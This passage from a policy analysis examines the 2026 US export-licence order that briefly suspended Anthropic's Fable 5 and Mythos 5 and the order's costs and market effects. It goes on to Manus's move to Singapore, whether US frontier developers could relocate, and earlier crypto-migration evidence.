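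On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. According to Bove (2026), the department lifted the whole requirement on 30 June, and Lutnick confirmed this on X. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

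### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item, without consulting the public first. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters the department had never used the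 2018 power before. The licence requirement went well beyond the countries the regulation names and covered people with no intelligence role, such as a Canadian accountant.

The main legal dispute is over whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes calling this a release as a considerable stretch. It compares the answers to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it.

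The bureau's past practice also counts against the letter. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

The government also has arguments on its side. Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. A foreign competitor can also send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access can transfer some of the model's abilities. Some answers may also be controlled information. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a US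 model to write code for a missile guidance system.

The last argument is the most plausible, but it applies only to dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers.

The economic effects depend on which of these theories is right. If the rule controls only the weights, customers lose nothing, and it mainly affects foreign employees who work with the weights directly. If it controls dangerous answers, it would require better filters. Only a control on access cuts off every foreign customer, and that is how Anthropic read the letter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department lifted the requirement a week later, so a court had little time to rule on the question.

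### From foreign users to everyone

The letter left US citizens and permanent residents free to use both models, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls this the "net effect" of the order. The company later explained that it cut them off because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

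Blocking internet addresses outside the United States wouldn't have been enough to comply, because the requirement also covered foreign persons inside the country. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a developer has 10 million users in the United States and 5% of them are foreign persons. A nationality check that caught 99% of those 500,000 people would still let 5,000 through, and each could expose the company to a penalty. Anthropic had a few hours' notice and didn't have such a check in place.

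With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have built a system to check its customers' nationality. Banks routinely verify their customers' identity, and in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Under a permanent rule, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to keep selling to verified Americans. US customers therefore lost access as much because of the lack of notice as because of the rule itself. A permanent rule would more likely have added a cost for each customer, which a developer can pass on in its prices.

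The second letter avoided the verification problem for Mythos 5 by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. A list of approved organisations works for a restricted product with a few institutional customers, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The exemption for staff mattered because the first letter had barred some of Anthropic's own researchers from using the models they worked on. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could exclude the people needed to fix the safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) claims that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at US labs, because up to 70% of the labs' technical staff are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the letter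 didn't cover, so the share locked out must be lower.

Security teams also lost access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. CEPA argues that the order hurt defenders, though it is hard to say how much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before the release of Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model. But organisations often disclose a vulnerability weeks after finding it, so June's total may mostly reflect work done before the order.

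Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it came back, because Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops more harmless coding requests. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but subscribers will have more of their harmless requests blocked for as long as it stays as strict.

### What the delay cost

The licence application would probably have been cheap. If it took 1,000 hours at $150 an hour, the rate the Commerce Department assumed in its 2024 reporting proposal, it would have cost $150,000. The 18-day delay cost Anthropic more than that if the absence of Fable 5 reduced its profit by more than about $8,300 a day.

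It almost certainly did. Fable 5 cost customers $50 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). If half of that was profit, selling 330 million fewer output tokens a day would have been enough. In the week of Fable 5's release, customers sent Anthropic's models about 850 billion input tokens a day through OpenRouter, one of the platforms that sell access to them. That is more than 2,000 times as many, though the comparison is rough because it sets input tokens for all of Anthropic's models against output tokens for Fable 5 alone.

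Anthropic lost only part of what Fable 5 would have earned, because customers could use its older models. If Fable 5 would have brought in $5 million a day in profit and the older models recovered 60% of that, the net loss would be $2 million a day, or $36 million over 18 days. That is 240 times the cost of the application. On 12 June Anthropic also had to allow for a much longer ban, since the letter applied "until further notice".

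The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found the lead on its capabilities index had changed 17 times since February 2024. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks. A model that lost 18 of those 49 days would lose 37% of its time in the lead.

The 37% figure doesn't measure how much of Fable 5's potential revenue Anthropic lost, because a model can keep selling after a better one appears. Anthropic passes requests that Fable 5's filters block to the older Opus 4.8, and Chinese models are widely used although Epoch AI finds that they trail the US frontier by seven months on average. If Fable 5 sells for a year, 18 days is 5% of that time. The length of a model's lead also varies widely around the median. GPT-4 led for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months.

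How long a model remains the best available matters most with customers who switch to whichever model is best. The length of the ban hurt Anthropic with these customers because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese models remained on sale throughout. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses had built products on it.

### Did customers switch to Chinese models?

Four days after the order, Gordon suggested that it might give a big boost to open-source models, including Chinese ones. The Chinese developer Z.ai had just announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it advertised as a model that no government could withdraw. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

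OpenRouter's traffic data allow a partial check. *Quantitative Analysis*, an online study of the data, calculated each developer's weekly share of the tokens that customers sent to models on the platform. It concluded that Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the ban and that GLM gained most of that share.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
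| Total traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The figures don't show a shift to Chinese models. The five Chinese developers together had a slightly smaller share at the end of June than before the order. Z.ai gained 6.7 points after the release week, but the other four lost 8.5, so Z.ai's new traffic could have come entirely from them. Companies missing from the table grew from almost nothing to about 5% of traffic. If most of them were Chinese, the combined Chinese share would have risen a little.

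Anthropic's 3.1-point loss of share is measured from the week of 9 June, when people were trying Fable 5, so part of it is the loss of Fable 5's own traffic. Compared with the week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points, while its volume rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion.

The daily data suggest that the release of GLM-5.2 contributed more to Z.ai's traffic gain than the absence of Fable 5 did. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.1, had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. From 13 to 15 June, after Fable 5 was gone, it handled between 36 and 50 billion a day. Z.ai's traffic rose only on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 appeared on the platform. It reached 600 billion tokens the next day and then settled at about 330 billion a day. The daily figures also imply that Z.ai had nearly 2% of traffic in early June, rather than the 0% shown in the weekly table, so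 its real gain was smaller than 6.7 points.

Developers had good reasons to try GLM-5.2 even if they could still use Fable 5. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* ranks it second only to Opus 4.8 on three tests of coding work that takes several hours, and *Quantitative Analysis* puts its price at a tenth of Fable 5's. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe its release as a response to the order, but Z.ai couldn't have trained a 744-billion-parameter model in a few days, so the order influenced at most the release date and the advertising.

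Chinese models had also become popular on OpenRouter long before June. Their share of usage rose from about 2% in mid-2025 to more than 50% a year later, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026). Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, reported 61% in February, so the Chinese majority was not an effect of the order. Sacra attributes much of the recent growth to developers who use cheaper models for easier tasks.

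OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. OpenAI, one of the world's largest developers, had less than 5% of the platform's traffic. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and can change models easily, so if the order had caused a large shift, it should have shown up there first. Anthropic's direct sales don't appear in the data. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) points out that token counts also give too little weight to expensive models. A million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

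A company that relies on one developer may also sign up with a second as a backup, which would barely show in traffic data because the backup would get almost no requests until the first developer failed. If a backup costs $100,000 a year and an outage would cost $2 million, the backup pays for itself when the company puts the yearly chance of an outage above 5%. The order may have persuaded some customers that the risk is higher than that, and they wouldn't necessarily have changed their minds when Fable 5 returned.

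### Responses abroad

Politicians in several countries reacted within days, mostly by calling for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that a foreign government can't switch off. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many of these reactions. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity. A German member of the European Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and the UK. None of these statements included a funding commitment.

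Much of the policy that people linked to the order predated it. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package aims for an estimated €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. One of its laws would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public services off Microsoft's systems, and South Korea had set up a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models.

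After the order, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, proposed in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that public bodies prefer European suppliers and that European countries reserve some of their public computing power for frontier research. The council acknowledged that the underlying trends had been building for some time. It also warned that data centres on French soil wouldn't prevent a similar cut-off if they ran American services. The order matters to a European government choosing a model, but it gives less reason to build data centres in Europe for American companies.

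In response, Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of US export controls, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on one from China's Alibaba. Work on both models must have started before 12 June. Gordon reports that Japan also suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would only replace one American supplier with another.

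An analyst who wanted to attribute a government's decision to the order would have to find a budget, contract or law that changed after 12 June and compare it with earlier plans. The reactions collected in June don't meet that test, but they show that foreign governments now think Washington might withdraw access to American models, which could affect purchases for years.

### One order and a standing licence

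The order shows that the United States can stop a developer from serving a released model within an evening, at least when the developer holds the weights. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed and negotiated. The order also shows that a rule aimed at some customers can cut off all of them.

The June 2026 licence requirement is little evidence about entry, because a start-up wouldn't abandon a frontier model over an order that lasted 18 days and applied to one competitor. The order was also too short to affect where companies put their research or what they charge.

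A standing licensing regime would have different costs from the June requirement. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted, how long a decision would take and who would make it. Under a standing regime, a company would know most of the answers before it applied. It could then test its model against the criteria, prepare a nationality check if it needed one and plan its launch around the waiting time, and customers wouldn't lose a product they were already using.

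Published criteria would also have to apply to more than one company. If the standard had been the ability to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, it would, according to Anthropic, have covered several older models, including GPT-5.5. The department would have had to restrict all of them or leave Fable 5 unrestricted. A general rule might be milder for each developer but do the public more harm overall, because it would delay every new frontier model. The June order gives no basis for estimating that total harm.

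Anthropic itself wants the government to have a legal power to block unsafe models, through a transparent process based on technical facts. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate security risks and proportionate remedies for them. If the department had used an intermediate remedy, such as giving Anthropic two weeks to improve the filter while Fable 5 stayed online, most of the losses described above wouldn't have occurred, although any danger from the jailbreak would have continued during that time.

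Meanwhile, something close to a licence requirement developed informally. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded from the June letter that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. This overstates the law, but on 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Sobhan (2026) also reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI may have agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, or because it was already working with officials under the voluntary process. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models. On the day the department lifted the licence requirement, Anthropic was still working out with officials which other organisations, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

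## Manus's move to Singapore, and whether a US developer could leave

The June licence requirement worked within hours because Anthropic has its offices, staff and bank accounts in the United States. A developer that feared another such order might consider moving abroad. Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then sold itself to Meta, shows how a home government can respond.

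### The sale and its reversal

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip or analysing financial data. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, built the agent on other companies' language models and was never a frontier developer. The start-up grew out of companies registered in Beijing, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Its early backers reportedly included the Chinese investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG (Fortune, 2025).

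The American venture capital firm Benchmark then invested $75 million in Manus, and the US Treasury raised questions about the investment. Manus moved to Singapore almost immediately afterwards, in the summer of 2025. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) adds that Beijing had reportedly approved the move.

On 29 December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, for a reported $2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. In January China's commerce ministry began investigating the deal. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency, summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country. Three unnamed people gave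 this account to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw from it. It gave no reasons. The deal had apparently closed by then, since Manus's website described the company as part of Meta. Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it cut its ties with Manus in June. By July Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder (Dina, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, 2026).

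Manus announced in August that it was preparing to operate independently again and formally did so on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In October it raised more than $500 million from a group that included Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund (China Money Network, *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition*, 2026). Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that it is also hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market.

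### What moved and what China could still reach

Little of Manus was still Chinese by the usual signs of a company's nationality. It had moved its headquarters and core technical staff to Singapore, dismissed most of its other employees in China and stopped serving Chinese customers, and its parent company was Singaporean.

China nevertheless treated the technology as its own because engineers had developed it there, and it did not need Singapore's cooperation to exert pressure. It gained leverage over the two founders once they had travelled to Beijing. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year in advertising revenue from China, which Semafor suggests may have made it reluctant to resist.

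Singapore didn't object when China blocked Meta's deal with Manus. In July 2026 its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China had not violated local law and that a company's home government decides, on national-security grounds, whether it may relocate to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A company moving there therefore shouldn't expect Singapore to protect it from the government it is leaving.

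In its statement, the NDRC cancelled the sale but did not order Manus to return to China. Manus later gained new Chinese investors and renewed its interest in the Chinese market, and both changes may reflect commercial needs as well as political pressure.

### Why Manus moved

Manus's best-supported motive for moving is avoiding American investment rules. It left just after the Treasury questioned Benchmark's investment, and Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* claims that the company wanted to sidestep US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. However, neither account quotes a founder giving this reason.

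Access to capital is largely the same motive, since the restrictions mattered to Manus because it wanted American money. Access to foreign models may also have been a motive, but this is less certain. In The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*, Yinglan Tan, a venture capitalist in Singapore, lists US frontier models among the city's attractions for Chinese founders. OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, 2026). That access would make Singapore attractive to companies whose products run on other developers' models, but it doesn't establish why Manus moved there.

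The founders may also have moved to sell the company. They left in July and agreed to Meta's offer in December, but Manus had grown quickly in the meantime, so the timing doesn't prove that they had planned a sale when they left.

Chinese AI rules, such as the requirement to register generative AI services offered to the public, are the weakest explanation for the move. Registration is a market-access rule, so Manus could have avoided it by not serving the Chinese public, without moving anyone to Singapore. The company's current plan to build products for China also suggests that it doesn't consider the rules prohibitive.

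Manus is therefore poor evidence that AI regulation drives developers out of a country. Manus most likely wanted to escape an American rule that restricted its investors because the company counted as Chinese.

### Closed route or mishandled exit?

After the NDRC's decision, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told The Straits Times that for Chinese companies hoping to pass as Singaporean, "this road is over". China's state broadcaster condemned "washing-style" expansion abroad. On this view, a company that starts with Chinese engineers and resources remains subject to Beijing's control wherever it registers.

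Others blamed Manus and Meta. Grace Shao, a China AI analyst, told Semafor that companies normally build up a Singaporean operation deliberately and that Manus had left it to the last minute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought anyone familiar with the field would have known that selling to Meta risked angering Beijing. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong called Manus an extreme outlier, because most Chinese companies open a second headquarters or an international subsidiary without trying to erase their origins.

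Both readings fit what happened if moving and selling are considered separately. Beijing reportedly approved the move and intervened only when an American company bought Manus. So in April 2026, a Chinese founder could still hope to relocate but could no longer count on selling to a US technology company afterwards.

China has since tightened its control over departures. That April, officials reportedly told promising AI companies to refuse American capital unless they had approval. On 1 July, new rules extended supervision to the whole life of an overseas investment. For cautious companies, these rules work like a licensing requirement even where they may not require approval. Lim and Loo (2026), in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, quote a lawyer who expects AI companies to seek approval whenever they are unsure whether they need it, which would slow their investments.

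The government also limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek earlier in the year, and in September it began requiring some of their spouses and children to get approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The article cautions that these restrictions aren't necessarily linked to Manus. Separate rules in force since 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

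On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including agents and the core technology of the largest models, to its list of controlled exports. The controls are still a draft, although Hindustan Times describes them as laws already passed. An interim duty to register before exporting any of the listed technologies took effect immediately. It covers, among other things, changes that put Chinese technology under a foreign owner's control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) concludes that this effectively codifies the Manus case, because a similar deal would eventually need an export licence even if the company had already moved its legal seat.

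The draft is more lenient towards companies that expand abroad under Chinese ownership. The ministry promises automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate overseas, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A developer could then have servers in Malaysia and customers in Brazil, provided control stayed in China.

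### Are more founders leaving?

In the days after the NDRC's decision, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, predicted that founders would leave China earlier to avoid getting stuck there. By late 2026 there were accounts of this happening. The most detailed, the Hindustan Times article apparently reprinted from The Economist, reports that entrepreneurs have become more discreet about moving but haven't stopped. Several new arrivals in Singapore said they wouldn't go back, citing reports of the travel restrictions on relatives.

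The article gives no count of the companies or founders that moved before or after the new rules. Its main corporate example is registered in Singapore, but contractors in Chengdu do most of the engineering. The company's managers think investors would value it ten to 15 times higher in America, so they would have a strong reason to register abroad even without a new Chinese rule. The article also cites a Carnegie China study of where leading Chinese AI researchers did their postgraduate studies, which ranks Singapore fifth among foreign and domestic destinations. The ranking is evidence that some researchers go to Singapore to study, but it doesn't show that anyone moved there because of rules adopted in 2026.

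Bloomberg counted more than 40 AI companies that opened or announced a Singapore office in 2026. Almost half are American, about a fifth are European, and the Chinese group is "much smaller", according to The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026). Most of the companies keep their headquarters elsewhere. The count could also miss Chinese founders who move to Singapore and start a company there.

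Some prominent Chinese AI companies have gone the other way, moving their holding companies from places such as the Cayman Islands to the mainland, Hindustan Times reports, presumably to win approval for a stock-market listing. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The restrictions may well push some founders out early while keeping established companies in, but nobody has measured either effect.

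### The argument that US developers cannot leave

American developers have more to move than Manus did. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in 2026 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that the president could use existing powers to stop them from leaving, and probably would.

It considers a company that wants to escape the US government's influence entirely. Such a company can't keep renting servers from Amazon or Microsoft, because the government could enforce its orders through them. The company has to move its chips, money, staff and intellectual property out of the country.

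The chips are the easiest to stop because export controls already cover advanced AI chips, and shipping them abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps ownership. The president can tighten those controls without Congress. Redwood Research argues that smuggling wouldn't work at this scale, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need millions.

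The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop a company from moving its money abroad. The act lets him block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company leaving the country would have to deal with foreign landlords, banks or governments, so he could freeze its transfers even if no chips crossed the border. Violating either law can lead to prison.

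The company could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but Redwood Research thinks it would then fall behind its competitors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. The US government could threaten to cut off chip makers' access to American equipment and software unless they stopped supplying the company. Major international banks would refuse a customer under sanctions because they want to do business in the United States, so the company would struggle even to pay salaries.

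A frontier developer's departure would draw heavy press coverage, and both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Redwood Research points to the government's 10% stake in the chip maker Intel and to a Biden administration rule, since rescinded, that required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States. It expects the government to block even a move to an allied country, and concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to relocate.

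That conclusion applies only to leaving the country. These federal powers would not stop a developer from moving from California to Texas.

### Gradual moves, new companies and the courts

A company might avoid a confrontation by moving abroad gradually. It could build its next data centre in Norway, hire its next researchers in London and let the American share of its operations shrink. Each step would look like ordinary expansion. OpenAI is already involved in infrastructure projects in Europe, and Anthropic is among the companies that opened or announced a Singapore office in 2026. Redwood Research replies that officials would notice and object, and that the company would still depend on American banks and cloud providers. The point about dependence is stronger than the one about officials noticing, because they can't easily say when a series of foreign investments becomes a departure.

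The US also controls the use of advanced chips abroad. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to provide large amounts of computing from such chips to companies with headquarters in China, according to The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole*. The government adopted these rules after reports that Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips and computing through Southeast Asia, so its control is far from complete. But a developer that moved its training to Singapore could still need US permission to replace its hardware.

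Staff are harder to stop from leaving. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* calls it unthinkable that Western governments would restrict researchers as China does, and notes that even those working near the frontier are ordinarily free to take a better job. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has started AMI Labs, which Bloomberg counts among the European companies with a Singapore office. Redwood Research accepts that people can leave but doubts that they could compete using only what they remember, without the money, chips and model weights they left behind.

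A new company abroad isn't a relocation, and nothing suggests that LeCun left Meta because of AI rules. But if a strict US rule did prompt researchers to found companies elsewhere, the US would lose some of the regulated activity to other countries even if every existing developer stayed.

Courts might limit the president's powers. Judges have already ruled against tariffs that President Trump imposed under the emergency-powers act, though Redwood Research considers that ruling a poor precedent because tariffs are taxes and blocking a transaction is not. Congress's exemption of "informational materials" from the act may matter more. Federal judges halted Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020 partly because of it. A departing developer could argue that the exemption also covers model weights, but the outcome is hard to predict.

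Redwood Research also goes too far in saying that moving a company's intellectual property would be illegal. The January 2025 rule that controlled exports of advanced model weights would have supported this claim, but the government rescinded it that May. Officials would probably need to impose a new control before such a move became illegal. The June order to Anthropic showed that they can do that with a letter to one company, and transferring weights abroad looks much more like an export than answering a foreigner's prompt does. A developer might eventually win in court, but it would have to survive without its chips or bank accounts until then.

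Political will is the least certain part of the argument. The administration calls AI dominance a national-security imperative, yet it has been fairly lenient about selling chips abroad. Redwood Research answers that chip sales earn money for American companies and that a government can stop them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a developer that had left. This is a good reason to expect the government to resist a developer's leaving, but it is still a prediction, because no president has had to make that decision.

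### The relocation test for a small company and a large one

The relocation test shows why that uncertainty matters less for a large developer than for a small one. The figures below are invented and in millions of dollars. For the young company, the cost avoided includes the foreign investment it would lose by staying. If the government blocks the move, the company misses the gain and ends up worse off than if it had stayed, by the loss in the table. Moving therefore pays only if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the chance of blocking times the loss.

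| | Young company with few assets | Frontier developer with large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided by moving | 500 | 5,000 |
| Moving costs | 20 | 2,000 |
| Lost sales | 30 | 1,000 |
| Gain if nobody blocks the move | 450 | 2,000 |
| Loss if the home government blocks it | 150 | 100,000 |
| Chance of blocking above which moving doesn't pay | 75% | 2% |

The young company should move even if it thinks the government is more likely than not to stop it. Manus's experience may encourage others in this position. Before its October funding round, Manus was reportedly seeking a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay. It hasn't disclosed the valuation it got, and rising prices for AI companies could account for much of the difference, but the reversal evidently didn't ruin the company. The founders also lost the freedom to travel, which is harder to value in dollars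 and may deter others more than the financial risk. A founder who starts abroad avoids most of the risk, because there is little Chinese technology for Beijing to claim.

If the government blocked the move, the frontier developer could have its accounts frozen and get no new chips while its competitors kept training. The developer should stay even if Redwood Research has greatly overestimated the government's willingness to block it. At a 10% chance of blocking, the expected loss is $10 billion, and moving would make financial sense only if it avoided more than about $14 billion in costs. No reporting rule comes close to costing that much. A licensing rule that kept a developer's best models off the market for years might, which would give the developer a financial reason to try to leave despite the risk.

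## Token sales, cryptocurrency mining, apps and data centres: where responses were measured

No frontier developer has yet moved abroad to escape a rule, and there are so few of them that one departure would be weak evidence about the rest. Other digital industries offer more cases, and studies of them cover four responses that matter for AI rules: companies changing their legal seat, computing moving abroad, new products failing to appear, and investment flowing into the country that made the rule.

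### Token sales after the DAO Report

In an initial coin offering, a start-up raises money by selling digital tokens to investors online. In July 2017 the US securities regulator, the SEC, concluded in its DAO Report that the tokens of a blockchain venture called The DAO were securities. The report did not change the law, but its reasoning applied to many other tokens, and enforcement actions followed.

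Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, examine whether offerings then shifted to Europe. They grouped offerings from 2014 to 2021 by month and into eight world regions, and compared Europe's change after July 2017 with the average change in the other seven regions. By this measure, Europe gained about 14 offerings a month, from a base of 2.6.

Most of that figure comes from the worldwide boom in token sales. Europe started with far more offerings than the average region, so it would have gained more than the others even if all had grown at the same rate. The study's raw counts show this.

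| | January 2014 to June 2017 | July 2017 to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 109 | 1,008 |
| Seven other regions together | 145 | 1,014 |
| Europe's share | 43% | 50% |

If Europe's offerings had grown at the same rate as the other regions', it would have had about 760 in the second period, and the method would still have shown a gain of about nine a month. Europe had about 250 more than that, a substantial excess of 32%. Sharma and colleagues get the same percentage from an alternative model that compares growth rates.

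It is less clear that the extra offerings came from the United States. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their main calculation with North America in place of Europe, they found a small gain of about 1.3 offerings a month. North America could have lost offerings to Europe and still grown during the boom, but without an estimate of that loss, nobody can calculate leakage. Europe also had its own attractions. Switzerland's regulator published guidance on tokens in February 2018, and Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein passed laws meant to attract blockchain companies. Leaving out six European crypto hubs, including Switzerland and Malta, cuts the estimated European gain from 14 offerings a month to under six.

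The data mostly record where an issuer registered, so a team that set up a Swiss company could have stayed in California. The authors decline to claim that the DAO Report caused the shift, because they have only eight regions and only one was "treated". But they cite earlier work by Bellavitis, Cumming and Vanacker, who found that restrictions in one country were followed by short-lived increases in token offerings elsewhere.

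### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that process the currency's transactions in exchange for new coins. China banned bitcoin mining in June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates miners' locations using data from four mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools covered about 37% of the network (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*).

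The series has no control group, but the break is sharp enough to need little statistical analysis. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the whole network lost 38% of its computing power in June, and declared mining in China dropped to zero. The January 2022 figures below come from *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

| Share of reported mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
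|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The American share of mining doubled between April and August, largely because China's 46% dropped out of the total. That alone would have nearly doubled every other country's share and raised the United States to 31%, even if no one had added machines. Absolute figures are a better guide to US growth. US mining rose from 26 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion calculations) in June to 43 in August and 71 the following January. By December the network had almost returned to its size before the ban.

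Some of this growth would have happened anyway. China's share had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share had quadrupled. Nobody tracked individual computers, so the data can't separate those shipped out of China from new ones that American companies bought.

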